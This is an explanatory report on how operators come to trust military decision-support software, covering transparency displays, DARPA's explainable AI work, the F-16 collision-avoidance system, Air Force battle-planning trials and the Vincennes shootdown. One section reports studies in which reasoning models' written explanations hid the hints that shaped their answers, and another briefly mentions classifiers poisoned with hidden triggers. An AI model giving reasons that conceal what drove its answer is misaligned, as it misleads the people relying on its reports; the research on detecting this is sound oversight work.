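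Telling students why the aid might make mistakes prevented this loss of trust. It also made them rely on the aid more, even when this was unwarranted.

The students seem to have forgiven errors because they understood them, but knowing why a system errs is different from knowing how often. An analyst who learns that a detector sometimes mistakes shadows for people can be more careful in woodland. But the same explanation fits a detector that makes this mistake once a week and one that makes it every few minutes.

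Wang, Jamieson and Hollands (2009) instead told people how often an aid was right. Bryant (2009), in *Combat Identification (15au)*, summarises their work for Canada's defence research agency. The aid in the experiment imitated a device meant to prevent friendly fire. A unit on a soldier's rifle sends a laser query, and a transponder on a friendly soldier's helmet replies. If no reply comes, the figure ahead may be an enemy, a civilian or a friend with a broken transponder.

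Participants struggled to estimate the aid's reliability themselves. Those who thought it reliable tended to trust it, and those who trusted it tended to rely on it, whether or not they were right about its reliability. When the experimenters told them the true figure, their trust and reliance became appropriate. To judge this, the researchers calculated how ready to shoot an ideal participant would be, given the proportion of enemies and the payoffs for each outcome, and compared real participants with that ideal.

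Soldiers in the field would also need an idea of the base rate, meaning the share of figures they encounter that are enemies. If enemies never reply and one friendly transponder in five is broken, a figure that doesn't reply has an 83 per cent chance of being an enemy when half the figures are enemies, but only a 36 per cent chance when a tenth are.

### The US Army's transparency model

In 2014 Jessie Chen and colleagues proposed a model of what software should show its operator, and the US Army has used it in much of its research on the subject. *The Operationalisation of Agent Transparency and Evidence for Its Impact* (Bhaskara, 2017) describes the model's three levels. At the first level, the display shows what the software is doing and proposing. The second level adds the reasons, and the third adds the predicted outcome and how uncertain that prediction is. The levels follow a theory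 that pilots and others keep track of a situation by noticing things, understanding them and predicting what comes next.

In *Intelligent Agent Transparency In Human-Agent Teaming For Multi-Uxv Management*, Mercado, Rupp and colleagues (2016) tested displays based on the model. Participants sent unmanned vehicles on missions, and for each mission the software recommended a plan and offered a backup. Its recommendation was wrong in three of the eight missions because of outside information, such as the commander's intent or fresh intelligence.

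Every participant did eight missions with each of three displays. One showed the recommended plan with no reasons. Another added reasons, such as the speed and coverage of the vehicles. The third also listed the software's uncertainties, such as how fog would affect a vehicle's speed.

Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft (2024), in *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use*, gave 131 students a similar task. The students chose between two vehicles based on travel time, fuel and how easily an enemy could spot each one, after allowing for rain and other route conditions. Software recommended a vehicle and was right 75 per cent of the time. Each student did 100 missions with a display that showed little more than how heavily the software weighted each factor, and another 100 with added bar charts showing how it had scored the vehicles and which conditions it had allowed for.

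| Display | Right advice accepted | Wrong advice rejected | All choices correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mercado: plan only | 76% | 55% | 68% |
| Mercado: reasons added | 87% | 67% | 80% |
| Mercado: uncertainty added too | 89% | 81% | 86% |
| Tatasciore: weights only | 86% | 72% | 83% |
| Tatasciore: reasons added | 91% | 73% | 87% |

The last column combines the other two according to how often the software was right in each experiment.

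In both experiments, people accepted more correct advice when they could see the reasons for it. This is decent evidence for the planners who say that unexplained software is wasted. Tatasciore's students rejected 14 per cent of the correct recommendations without reasons and 9 per cent with them. In 20 practice missions before the main task, they had chosen the right vehicle without the software about 83 per cent of the time. The software therefore seems to have improved their accuracy only when it gave reasons, although 20 missions give a rough estimate of how accurate they would have been alone in the main task.

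Seeing the software's reasons helped Mercado's participants reject more wrong advice, but made almost no difference to Tatasciore's students, who still accepted over a quarter of the wrong recommendations. The students could have caught the errors by comparing the map with the bar chart. If the software had overlooked rain, for example, the rain symbol appeared on the map but not in the bar chart. Tatasciore and colleagues suspect that people may not examine such displays closely enough.

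The results may also disagree because the errors came from different sources. In Mercado's experiment, Bhaskara notes, the supporting information was always accurate, and when the recommendation was wrong, the cause was something outside that information. In Tatasciore's, the reasons contained the mistake too, and a bar chart based on a miscalculation can look the same as a correct one. Officers can expect both kinds of error, since military software will sometimes lack the commander's latest instructions and sometimes have bad data.

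Mercado's larger gains also rest on fewer cases, because each participant saw only three wrong recommendations with each display.

Adding more detail to an explanation can undo its benefit. Bhaskara describes an experiment by Wright and colleagues in which software advised people to change a convoy's route. People accepted wrong advice less often when they saw a reason for it, such as dense fog in the area. When the display also showed how old that information was, much of the improvement disappeared. A good staff officer would ask about the age of the information, but the participants had no clear way to use it.

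Showing uncertainty doesn't seem to reduce trust much. Mercado's participants trusted the software's recommendations most when it listed its uncertainties. *Effects Of Agent Transparency On Human-Autonomy Teaming Effectiveness* (2017), which covers two studies, reports that trust rose with transparency but stopped rising when the display added uncertainty.

### Confidence labels

About half of Tatasciore's students also saw a label showing whether the software was "highly" or "somewhat" confident in each recommendation. They knew the two labels meant 90 and 60 per cent confidence, and both were accurate.

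The students used the labels. They rejected 74 per cent of wrong advice when it had the lower label, and 64 per cent when it had the higher one. They also accepted correct advice slightly less often when it had the lower label. The two effects roughly cancelled out, so overall these students did no better than those who saw no labels.

Labels could not have helped much in this task. When the software was somewhat confident, students made the right choice about 82 per cent of the time, far more often than if they had simply accepted its advice. When it was highly confident, they were right about 88 per cent of the time, slightly less often than if they had always accepted its advice. The labels could mainly have saved students time, by letting them accept the highly confident advice and concentrate on the rest. But every mission had its own 25-second limit, so students could not use time saved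 on one mission for another. An analyst with a single deadline for reviewing 400 detections could gain much more.

Tatasciore and colleagues also describe a 2006 experiment by McGuirl and Sarter, in which pilots had to deal with ice forming on their aircraft. Pilots who saw an aid's confidence change from case to case showed less automation bias than those who knew only its overall reliability. But many of them always rejected low-confidence advice, even when it was right. If there is only one alternative and the pilot has no other evidence, it is a mistake to reject advice that has a 60 per cent chance of being right.

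### Four explanations of one detection

Suppose a detector labels a long vehicle under trees in a drone image as a rocket launcher, but the analyst suspects it is a lorry carrying pipes. Software could explain the label in several ways.

To highlight the regions that influenced a detection, the software covers each small patch of the image in turn, reruns the detector and records how far the score for "rocket launcher" falls. If covering the tubes reduces the score from 0.90 to 0.35 and covering the wheels hardly changes it, the software colours the tubes red. This shows the analyst that the detector responded to the tubes. It doesn't confirm that the object is a rocket launcher, because a lorry full of pipes also has tubes, just as a wooden decoy has a turret.

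One way to explain a result is to show the analyst similar past examples. The detector converts every image into a long list of numbers, and the software displays the training images whose lists are closest to that of the new image, with their correct labels. If these examples all show launchers in open desert, the analyst has a good reason to doubt the result. A fair display would also include the closest images of lorries, because the nearest examples will usually support whatever answer the detector gave.

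Some software explains a detector's answer by searching for the smallest change to the image that would turn "rocket launcher" into "lorry". Developers have to restrict the search to realistic changes, because otherwise it tends to find scattered pixel changes that nobody can see. The search might show that the detector would have chosen "lorry" if the tubes had been a metre shorter. The analyst can then measure the tubes in another photograph, although the detector's cutoff between launchers and lorries may be wrong.

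A detector can display its confidence by converting its raw scores into percentages that add up to 100. These percentages are often too high, so developers check them on images kept out of the training set. If the detector is right about only 80 per cent of the images it scored at 95 per cent, developers lower the displayed figure to 80. An analyst can use this figure to decide whether to act or look again, but it does not show what might be wrong, and it is reliable only for images like those in the check.

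### What DARPA's programme found

DARPA's explainable AI programme ran from 2017 to 2021. It aimed to help users "better understand, trust, and effectively manage" AI, according to *DARPA’s Explainable AI (XAI) program* (Gunning, Vorm and colleagues, 2021). Its user studies had about 12,700 participants, of whom 10,800 took part without supervision, for instance through a crowdsourcing website. Turek's presentation of DARPA's work, *Explainable AI (XAI)*, lists the main conclusions.

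People preferred AI that explained its decisions. But explanations improved their performance only when a task was hard enough that they needed help, and the effort of interpreting an explanation could worsen it. Explanations were more helpful when the AI was wrong, and particularly valuable in unusual cases.

That last conclusion is the most encouraging for the military, but it is hard to reconcile with Tatasciore's result. Turek gives no effect sizes and attributes the conclusions to a 2019 evaluation of the programme's first phase, so they may not reflect all of the later work. The programme also covered many kinds of explanation, and a heat map that highlights the sky instead of the vehicle is a more obvious warning than a missing rain symbol.

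The preference for explanations matters even if the explanations don't improve decisions. Officers choosing between two tools may pick the one that displays explanations, so its supplier could win contracts without showing that the tool helps anyone make better decisions.

In one of the programme's projects, Rutgers University and GE Healthcare tested explanation by example on radiologists. An algorithm looked for collapsed lungs, a common battlefield injury, and the software selected the past scans that would best teach a radiologist why the algorithm had reached its answer. The radiologists came to predict the algorithm's answer better than they could predict whether the patient had a collapsed lung.

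For an engineer, being able to predict a detector's output is a success. But an analyst looking at a drone image needs to find out whether the vehicle in it is a launcher. Predicting how the detector will label the vehicle is useful only if the analyst also knows when the detector is likely to be wrong.

Some of the programme's clearest results were for engineers. A technique from Berkeley compared the evidence behind each classification with the evidence the model had used in training, and corrected some of the mistakes, raising accuracy on a set of aircraft images from 87.5 to 88.9 per cent. Another tool helped people find "poisoned" classifiers, which an attacker has trained to fail when a hidden trigger appears. As of September 2020, a person with the tool did better than the available automated systems. Operators usually have less time to study an explanation than engineers, who can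 spend days on a single one before a system goes into service.

### Evidence from intelligence work and civilian studies

In *The Devil You Don't Know*, a study for the US National Intelligence University, Hood (2023) gave people tasks like those of intelligence analysts, such as counting the four-door sedans in an image. Participants received a suggested answer from what they believed was an AI. The simple version gave only a number, while the fuller version gave the output of six statistical models and scores showing which model fitted the data best.

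Experienced professionals were more accurate with the fuller version. They said they had relied on the AI more, but they hadn't. Skitka also found a gap between what people said and what they did, but in the opposite direction.

It is unclear why the table of statistics helped. The table couldn't show which car the AI had missed, and people didn't follow the AI more closely. Perhaps it made them take the task more seriously. Another of Hood's results fits this guess. Professionals who could choose how much detail they saw were more accurate, whichever version they chose, and disliked the AI less.

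The largest body of evidence comes from civilian experiments. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled over 100 of them. On average, people working with AI did worse than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better. The difference was 0.23 standard deviations (95 per cent confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39), which is small but unlikely to be due to chance. Adding explanations or showing the AI's confidence did not significantly change the difference.

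People and AI together did better than either alone when people outperformed the AI, but worse than the AI alone when the AI outperformed people, presumably because people overruled it in the wrong cases. Tatasciore's experiment fits this pattern, since the students were right more often than the software and benefited from it once they could see its reasons.

As software improves, human intervention does harm in more tasks, which is awkward for armed forces. The law and the commander's responsibility are still reasons to keep a human involved, and results from an experiment in which the AI is better on average may not carry over to a battlefield where the enemy is trying to fool it. The average across so many studies also combines heat maps with explanations that a person can check, so it doesn't show that every explanation is useless.

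In *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration*, Romeo and Conti (2025) reviewed 35 studies and similarly found that explanations can make a system more acceptable without making decisions more accurate. Very technical or misleading explanations may strengthen misplaced trust, particularly among less experienced professionals who know little about AI. Romeo and Conti think involving users more actively in the decision is a better remedy, which is consistent with Hood's results on choice.

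### When a language model gives its reasons

A heat map is a measurement of the detector, but a language model's explanation is more generated text, so the reasons it states may not be what produced the model's answer.

In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen, Benton and colleagues, 2025), researchers at Anthropic tested whether a model's written reasoning mentions what influenced its answer. They gave models multiple-choice questions, first without a hint and then with one, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured a particular answer. If a model switched to the answer in the hint, the hint had almost certainly influenced it. The researchers then checked whether the model's written reasoning mentioned the hint.

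"Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think" tested whether models disclose that they used a hint in the prompt to reach their answer. When the models used a hint, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in 25 per cent of cases and DeepSeek R1 in 39 per cent. In the rest, the reasoning gave other grounds for the answer. Claude's unfaithful explanations were also longer on average than its faithful ones, so a reader can't take length as a sign of honesty.

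Planted hints are a severe test, whereas *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (Arcuschin and colleagues, 2025) used pairs of ordinary questions, asking whether one thing was larger than another and then whether the second was larger than the first. A model that says yes to both and argues for each answer must be making up at least some of its reasons. GPT-4o mini showed this sort of pattern in 13 per cent of cases, DeepSeek R1 in 0.37 per cent and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, when it reasoned at length, in 0.04 per cent.

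The two sets of figures measure different things. A model that rarely contradicts itself on plain factual questions may still fail to disclose an influence on its answer when there is one. These models all date from early 2025 or before and developers have since replaced them, so the exact rates are out of date, but the method still works on any new model.

Messages in a headquarters often contain hints about what a commander prefers. Suppose a staff officer pastes in a message that mentions the general's liking for the northern route, and asks a model to compare it with the southern one. The model recommends the northern route and cites the road surface and the distance from enemy artillery. The officer can check both facts, but even if they are true, they don't show whether the model would have recommended the southern route if it hadn't seen the general's preference. To find out, the officer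 can delete the mention of that preference and ask again, several times if the answers vary.

### Whether people explain themselves any better

A common reply is that human experts also invent reasons after the fact, and nobody refuses to work with them. There is good evidence that people do this. *Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) describes shoppers who had to pick the best of four identical pairs of stockings. They chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left, but none mentioned its position, and nearly all denied that position had mattered.

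Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005) asked 120 people which of two faces they found more attractive. The researchers sometimes used sleight of hand to give participants the photograph they had rejected, then asked why they had chosen it. Participants noticed at most about a quarter of the swaps. When they missed one, they explained a choice they hadn't made, sometimes by citing features that only the rejected face had.

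The shoppers acknowledged what had influenced them less often than Claude, which mentioned the hint a quarter of the time. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because identical stockings gave the shoppers no real reasons to report, and neither study tested experts doing their own work. A better test would give intelligence officers and a model the same files, add the general's preference to half of them, and compare how often the preference changed the officers' and the model's advice and how often each admitted its influence.

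If the officers did just as badly, that would be a reason to rely less on what officers say about their own reasoning, but it wouldn't make the model's explanations any more faithful.

Commanders can also judge an officer's advice by more than the officer's explanation. They may have seen the officer's judgments turn out right or wrong for a year, and they can ask a second officer with a different background. A second copy of the same model is a poor substitute for a second officer because it will probably make the same mistakes as the first.

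In other ways a model is easier to check than a person. A tester can run it on thousands of old cases in an afternoon, and can repeat a question without the first answer affecting the second. An officer who has already recommended the northern route can't forget the general's preference and start again. The reply is right that demanding a perfectly faithful explanation from software is unreasonable when people can't give one, but the sensible response is to judge both by their results.

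### Which displays have the best support

One of the simplest displays, which shows how reliable the system is in the current conditions, is also the best supported. The Canadian researchers then tested ways to show this. Bryant reports that people distinguished targets better when a symbol degraded as reliability fell. They also relied on the aid more appropriately when the display combined reliability with the identification than when it showed them separately. By the same logic, the yellow box around a vehicle could fade when it starts to snow, though the developers would first need to know how well the detector works in snow.

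Listing specific doubts also looks promising. A note that fog may slow a vehicle gives the operator something to check, whereas a label such as "somewhat confident" only suggests that something might be wrong. This may be why Mercado's uncertainty display helped people reject wrong advice while Tatasciore's labels brought no overall benefit. But the two experiments differed in many other ways, so researchers should test both displays on the same task.

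It is worth showing operators reasons they can compare with other evidence, mainly because this stops them from rejecting good advice. The source data in the Israeli targeting experiment may have had this effect, although the study measured approval, not accuracy. Commanders shouldn't rely on such reasons to reveal errors unless someone is assigned to check them. The evidence is weakest for general explanations of why a system fails and for a language model's own account of how it reached its answer.

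Users need time to get used to any display. In another of Hood's experiments, people used an AI's advice to decide whether to produce films. The AI expressed its confidence either in words or as a percentage. Those who didn't consider themselves experts accepted more recommendations when the format changed between the practice round and the real one, even though the advice was no better. An update that only rewords a planning aid's output could therefore change how much a staff relies on it.

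## Simulators, exercises and field trials with military operators

Most of the experiments on advice and displays lasted no more than a few hours, but armed forces use a system for years. The longest record of how people come to trust such a system is about a safety system on the F-16 fighter.

### The F-16's ground collision system

Pilots sometimes fly a working aircraft into the ground because they become disoriented or pass out in a hard turn. When the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto-GCAS) detects that the aircraft is about to hit the ground, it takes control, levels the wings, pulls up at five times the force of gravity and then returns control to the pilot.

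Auto-GCAS pulls the aircraft up without needing the pilot's approval, so it is not a decision-support system. But pilots can switch it off, and whether they leave it on depends partly on how much they trust it.

Engineers had been working on the system since at least 1983. According to ASASI's *Distrust of Automation* (2017), slides that the US Air Force cleared for release, the system met "fierce resistance" from pilots even though it could save their lives.

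Older collision avoidance systems only warned the pilot. Lyons, Ho and colleagues (2015) explain in *Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System* that this wasn't enough because false alarms made pilots distrust the warnings, an unconscious pilot could not respond to them, and a disoriented one might respond wrongly. A system that flies the aircraft itself can save an unconscious pilot, but its false alarms are much worse because each one takes the controls away from a pilot who may be in combat.

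The designers therefore set three requirements, in order of priority: the system must do no harm to the pilot or the aircraft, must not impede the mission, and must avoid collisions.

Putting crash prevention last makes sense because pilots can switch the system off. The designers aimed to prevent up to 98 per cent of the crashes in the historical record. If half of all pilots switched off such a system, it would prevent only 49 per cent. A more cautious design that prevented 80 per cent and that everyone left on would save far more lives. Nearly every flight also ends safely without help, so a system that interfered would hinder every pilot, though very few would ever need it.

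The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations* mentions a pilot in an earlier DARPA test who turned off an AI assistant before it could help because he was convinced it would endanger him.

The Auto-GCAS team tested what pilots would tolerate by having them fly towards terrain and pull up when they reached the limit of their comfort. The pilots then rated their anxiety, which showed whether they had pulled up sooner or later than they meant to. The team called the time between that limit and the last moment at which the aircraft could still clear the ground the "nuisance budget". An automatic pull-up within this period is late enough not to annoy the pilot and early enough to clear the ground. Earlier designers had used height, but at 1,000 feet an aircraft in a steep dive has far less time left than one in a shallow descent.

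Lyons and colleagues interviewed 15 test pilots, whose trust in the collision avoidance system depended most on its ability to avoid false alarms. The pilots also trusted it more because they had seen it work in flight tests and because it pulled up the way they would have. Two arrowheads on the pilot's display move toward each other as a collision approaches, so the pilots could tell when the system was about to act.

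### What pilots thought after the saves

The Air Force began fitting Auto-GCAS across its F-16 fleet in 2013. Wright-Patterson Air Force Base's *AFOSR study evaluates trust in autonomous systems* reports that the first aircraft the system was credited with saving was flying over Syria. In May 2016 it rescued an allied pilot who had lost consciousness on a training flight, and by that August it had saved four pilots, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. ASASI's slides also list four confirmed saves as of 2017. The total is probably higher now.

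*A Longitudinal Field Study of Auto-GCAS Acceptance and Trust* (Ho, Sadler and colleagues, 2017) reports interviews with F-16 pilots from the first year of a longer study. The researchers sampled about 500 pilots through interviews and surveys between 2015 and 2018, according to a briefing published by the National Academies. Joseph Lyons, who led much of this work, says in Air University's *performance wing team researches human machine trust* that pilots have learned to appreciate that Auto-GCAS can save their lives, and that "it does not interfere very often".

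The system's lack of interference may have mattered more than its saves. There were four saves among hundreds of pilots, so nearly all of them knew about the saves only from other people, but every pilot could notice on an ordinary flight that the system didn't interfere. The field study can't show which mattered more, because it had no comparison group of squadrons that flew with the system but never heard of a save.

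Lyons and colleagues worry that pilots who expect a rescue because of the system's good record will fly more aggressively, and that the arrowheads could help them judge how close to the ground they can go. If pilots took these risks, the system would prevent fewer deaths than its test results suggest.

Auto-GCAS supports planners who say that distrust can leave a useful machine unused, but it also shows that better engineering may be the remedy. Designers of a target detector could measure how many false flags analysts will check before they start ignoring them, and tune the detector to produce fewer than that.

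Trust in Auto-GCAS was easier to earn than trust in a targeting tool would be. A pilot usually knows at once whether a pull-up was necessary, while analysts often get no such feedback. Auto-GCAS also does one narrow job and doesn't have to deal with an adversary's decoys.

### Rating trust during a mission

A questionnaire at the end of a mission can miss how much trust rose and fell during it. In *Effects of Human-Machine Interface Recommendation Accuracy on Trust when Controlling Collaborative Combat*, Scielzo and Lin (2025) instead had participants rate their trust while flying an F-16 simulator, using a five-point scale on a tablet. The scale blinked if the participant had not used it for 45 seconds. Of the 28 participants, 14 were pilots with a military background and an average age of 50, and the others had little or no flying experience. Both researchers work for CAE, which funded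 the study.

Participants flew four missions against enemy air defences with four drones. The drones combined their sensor data to score how likely each of five radar signals was to be a real target rather than a decoy. Participants were supposed to treat any score above 80 per cent as a recommendation to attack, though they could look up each drone's readings first. After each decision, they received a report on whether they had been right.

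Trust averaged 3.82 in the two missions where the advice was good throughout or at first, and 2.37 in the two where it was bad throughout or at first. People therefore adjusted their trust to the system's accuracy within a mission of 15 minutes or less, which is encouraging.

Scielzo and Lin also conclude that early accuracy "anchored" trust, because later changes in accuracy made no significant difference. Their design doesn't really support this, because the mission that began badly had three bad recommendations and two good ones, while the mission that began well had three good and two bad. Someone who gave every recommendation equal weight would also have trusted the system more in the mission that began well. A fair test would keep the numbers of good and bad recommendations the same across missions and change only their order. The paper's text and table also give different orders for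 two of the missions, and only the order in the text fits the results.

Researchers hope to use continuous ratings to build displays that adjust how much information they show as a pilot's trust changes. In this study, the ratings had no significant relationship with how often participants followed advice or identified signals correctly, but an ordinary questionnaire after each mission did. The researchers also tried to track trust through heart rate, but lost much of the data, partly because the simulator's metal shell blocked the wireless signal from the wrist sensors.

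### One faulty drone among four

When one machine in a group makes mistakes, people may stop trusting the others too. Psychologists call this the pull-down effect and had previously studied it only in the laboratory. *Study on fighter pilots and drone swarms sheds light on the dynamics* (Dolan, 2024) describes how Lyons and other researchers tested it on 13 experienced fighter pilots, some of them retired, in a realistic cockpit simulator.

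The pilots monitored four drones, reported any unusual behaviour and chose one drone to strike a ground target. In four of the six scenarios, one drone made errors. These errors increased the pilots' workload but did not significantly reduce their trust in the other three drones.

This is consistent with Muir and Moray's finding about independent components. The result is only weak evidence about analysts, though, because a pilot watching four drones can see which one is misbehaving, while an analyst whose detectors all draw the same yellow box may not be able to tell which detector is wrong. Giving the drones different names and apparent capabilities made no difference to the pilots, which suggests that labelling the boxes might not help much either.

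With only 13 pilots, the study could easily have missed a moderate loss of trust. Lyons told Dolan that other researchers need to repeat the study.

### Twenty-two operators and no clear difference

The US Army's aeromedical laboratory wanted a reliable way to raise and lower trust so that it could study how tiredness affects trust. *Designing a Trust Manipulation for Unmanned Aerial Systems* (Wilson, Long and colleagues, 2022) describes a one-hour simulated mission with 22 Army drone operators. The operators searched a crowded area for an important target while confirming or rejecting software alerts about possible enemy armoured vehicles. The software was right 90 per cent of the time for half of the operators and 70 per cent for the other half.

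The two groups' scores did not differ significantly on either of two trust questionnaires. The difference was less than 0.2 standard deviations, whereas the researchers had expected 1.0.

The study was too small to show whether operators care about reliability. The researchers had planned to recruit 34 people, which would have given them about an 80 per cent chance of detecting the large difference they expected. The pandemic cut recruitment to 22, and the chance fell to about 60 per cent. For a difference half as large, it was only about 20 per cent. The result is compatible with anything from a fairly large difference in the opposite direction to almost the full difference they expected.

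The groups did differ on two questions. Operators with the better system were more likely to say that it analysed problems consistently, and that they believed it over themselves when uncertain. But the questionnaires contained dozens of questions, and the answers to one or two would probably have differed by chance. Wilson and colleagues also report that accuracy affected trust most among the most tired operators. That analysis splits 22 people by accuracy and three levels of tiredness, which leaves an average of fewer than four in each group.

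The operators may also have had little reason to treat the two systems differently. Each alert only required them to look at a vehicle, which is worth doing whether alerts are right 70 or 90 per cent of the time. The difference in accuracy might have mattered more if they had been deciding whether to fire.

The Army was right to publish this result, because publishing only the successful small studies misleads readers. With 11 people in each group, a difference has to reach about 0.9 standard deviations to be statistically significant. If the true difference is 0.5, a study of this size can detect it only by overestimating it, reporting at least 0.9, nearly twice the real effect. A planner who reads only the successful studies will expect far too much from a change in reliability, a new display or a training course.

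### Battle plans by software and by crews

The US Air Force's Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming, or DASH, is a series of trials of planning software. In each one, companies have about two weeks to build a tool alongside battle managers, the people who direct aircraft and match weapons to targets. In May 2026 the Air Force ran a trial called MASH, which linked several tools.

| Trial | Task | Crews without AI | AI tools | Errors |
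|---|---|---|---|---|
| DASH-1, spring 2025 | A combat scenario | Baseline | Seven times faster | No more than crews |
| DASH-2, July 2025 | Matching weapons to targets | 3 plans in 16 minutes | 10 plans in about 8 seconds | Similar to crews; one tool about 70% valid |
| DASH-3, September 2025 | Plans involving several services | About 19 minutes; 48% valid | Under a minute | Best tool 97% valid |
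| MASH, May 2026 | Three linked tasks | 50–60 minutes for one tasking | Five or six taskings in the same time | Analysis under way in the first reports |

The MASH speeds come from one captain's account in DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools in latest battle management* (2026). The Air Force held another DASH in July 2026. Henley's official account, *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration in latest DASH*, includes no figures for speed or errors.

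The software is much faster, but how much faster depends on what one counts. Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) divided the DASH-2 times by the number of plans and got a factor of 400. DefenseScoop's *AI tools accelerated battle management decisions during latest Air Force DASH wargame* (2025) reports the Air Force's own figure for the same trial, a factor of 16.

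A commander would want to know how long it takes to get a plan that somebody has checked, and neither number measures this. If checking takes two minutes per plan, an operator needs 20 minutes to check all ten of the software's plans, longer than the crew took to write three by hand. Two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems, or about 300 per problem. If 70 per cent were valid, about 90 per problem would be wrong.

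The errors were also hard to spot. A general who helped run the series told The War Zone that a tool might choose an infrared weapon without allowing for cloud. A battle manager could catch that error by checking the weather, but would have to think to do so. The Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (2025) reports that the software was about as accurate as people. This doesn't contradict the general, since people make mistakes too.

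DASH-3 is the best evidence that software can plan better than people under pressure, but its results are easy to overstate, as the officer in charge, Colonel John Ohlund, acknowledged in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026). The Air Force deliberately gave crews unfamiliar problems, such as protecting a drifting Navy ship, and about 20 pages to read beforehand. People forgot details that the software retained. The company with the best tool had also reformatted all the data in advance, which a headquarters may not have time to do in a war.

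The published results compare only the best of six tools with human plans in general. Results for the other five tools would show what the Air Force could expect if it picked the wrong supplier.

The Air Force ran the trials and judged the plans itself, which is better than letting the companies do it, but the Air Force also wants the programme to succeed. In its announcements, it did not give the scoring rules or say whether the judges knew which plans came from software. Without the plans and the scores, outsiders can't check the 97 per cent figure or find out what was wrong with the other 3 per cent.

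DASH-1 had a different weakness, in that some of the seven-fold improvement could have come from practice. ExecutiveGov reports that crews first ran a scenario with their usual tools and then a similar one with the new software. The Air Force could have separated the effect of practice from that of the software by having half of the crews use the software first.

Even very accurate tools can produce an unreliable plan when many are used in sequence. Ohlund's team treats proposing courses of action as one of 13 steps towards an executable plan. If software did every step with 97 per cent accuracy and nobody caught its mistakes, only 67 per cent of plans would be free of errors, assuming the errors were independent. MASH linked three tools and so offered a chance to measure how errors accumulate, which makes its error figures more informative than its speed.

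The Air Force hasn't released the share of bad plans that crews noticed, which would be the most useful number for assessing trust. It may be able to, since its researchers collected data on operators' performance and workload. The official accounts instead quote participants, including a lieutenant who was sceptical about the technology until working with it. This fits the idea that experience builds trust, but a press office has little reason to quote someone who stayed sceptical.

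The accounts also don't mention an opponent who jammed the network or fed the software false reports. A tool that a crew learned to trust in Las Vegas might badly mislead them in a war against an enemy who had studied it.

Ohlund said none of the DASH-3 tools was ready for operational use. The trials used unclassified data because getting new software certified for the real networks can take months. *Will airmen trust AI?* (Tucker, 2026) reports that making leaders and operators comfortable with AI agents will require new doctrine, training and permissions.

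### Delegating to software that shares one's priorities

Battle managers can check whether a weapon works in cloud, but some decisions have no agreed right answer, such as which of two badly wounded soldiers a lone medic should treat first. DARPA's In the Moment programme studies whether people are more willing to delegate such decisions to software that decides as they would. Its aims go beyond decision support, because the software would eventually decide without a human.

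*AI Trust and Alignment in High-Stakes Decision-Making Environments* (Smith, Bedoya and colleagues, 2025) describes a pilot study for the programme. In it, 263 civilians with no medical training faced a series of simulated emergencies and saw an AI's decisions, some of which matched their own. One group saw the AI's reasons automatically, another had to press a button to see them, and a third saw none.

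People trusted the AI more when it agreed with them, with an odds ratio of 1.87. If half of those who disagreed with the AI gave it at least a certain trust rating, about 65 per cent of those who agreed with it would do so. People who saw no explanations seemed to trust it less, but that difference could easily have been due to chance. Explanations had the greatest effect on people who already agreed with the AI, which suggests that they may do less to persuade sceptical officers.

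It can be sensible to trust an adviser more when it agrees with you. Suppose a question has two possible answers, and a medic and the software are each right 70 per cent of the time and make independent mistakes. When they agree, they are right 84 per cent of the time. But this works only if the software reaches its answer independently. Software trained to copy the medic will agree even when the medic is wrong, and the medic's trust will rise anyway. If there is no right answer, agreement shows only that the two have similar priorities.

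Shared priorities could still be a good reason to delegate, since a commander who delegates a decision usually wants it made in a particular way. But the pilot study measured trust, and people may trust software without being willing to let it decide who gets treated. To find out whether trained medics hand over more decisions to software that shares their priorities, researchers would need to let them either make each decision or hand it over.

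## Accident inquiries: too much trust, too little, and bad data

Unlike simulator studies, accident inquiries reconstruct what people did when lives depended on their decisions. Three cases show different ways things can go wrong. An American cruiser shot down an airliner in 1988, Patriot missile batteries shot down two friendly aircraft in 2003, and American missiles hit an Iranian school in 2026.

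### The Vincennes and Iran Air 655

On 3 July 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Strait of Hormuz when Iran Air 655 took off for Dubai from Bandar Abbas, an airport that Iran's air force also used. Seven minutes later the Vincennes shot down the airliner, killing all 290 people on board.

The ship carried Aegis, a combat system that combines radar tracks and displays them to the crew. Rear Admiral William Fogarty led the US military's inquiry and compared the system's recordings with what the crew remembered. The recordings showed an aircraft in a commercial air corridor, climbing steadily and transmitting a civilian identification code. But crew members had told the captain, Will Rogers, that it was an Iranian F-14 fighter and was descending.

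At first, the sailor who checked the aircraft's identification signal received the civilian code. He then picked up a military code that the crew associated with F-14s. It probably came from a different aircraft at the airport, because he had left his equipment set to that range. Someone looked through a list of airline flights but missed this one, which had left 27 minutes late.

After that, several people interpreted what they saw as confirming that a fighter was approaching. Fogarty called this "scenario fulfillment", meaning that they unconsciously distorted the data to fit their expectations. They had some reason to expect an attack. Intelligence had warned of F-14s at Bandar Abbas, and a year earlier Iraqi missiles had killed 37 sailors on another American ship, USS Stark.

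The Aegis display made the mistake easier to make because it gave altitude as a number on a small screen, and someone had to compare successive readings to see whether an aircraft was climbing. Rogers had less than four minutes between learning of the possible threat and deciding to fire. Fogarty's report recommended giving officers the option of seeing altitude on the large screens.

The crew relied on what their colleagues said about the data and didn't notice that the data contradicted it. Nobody in Fogarty's account decided that Aegis was wrong, so this wasn't a case of too little trust in a machine. The commander of USS Sides, a nearby frigate that wasn't in a gunfight, was tracking the same aircraft and judged that it was no threat.

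Under the decision rule, a captain who thought that losing his ship would be about as bad as destroying an airliner should fire if the chance of an attack is above 50 per cent. If an F-14 really had been descending towards the Vincennes, Rogers could reasonably have put the chance higher than that. His estimate was wrong because of what his crew told him, although a screen in the same room showed the correct altitude.

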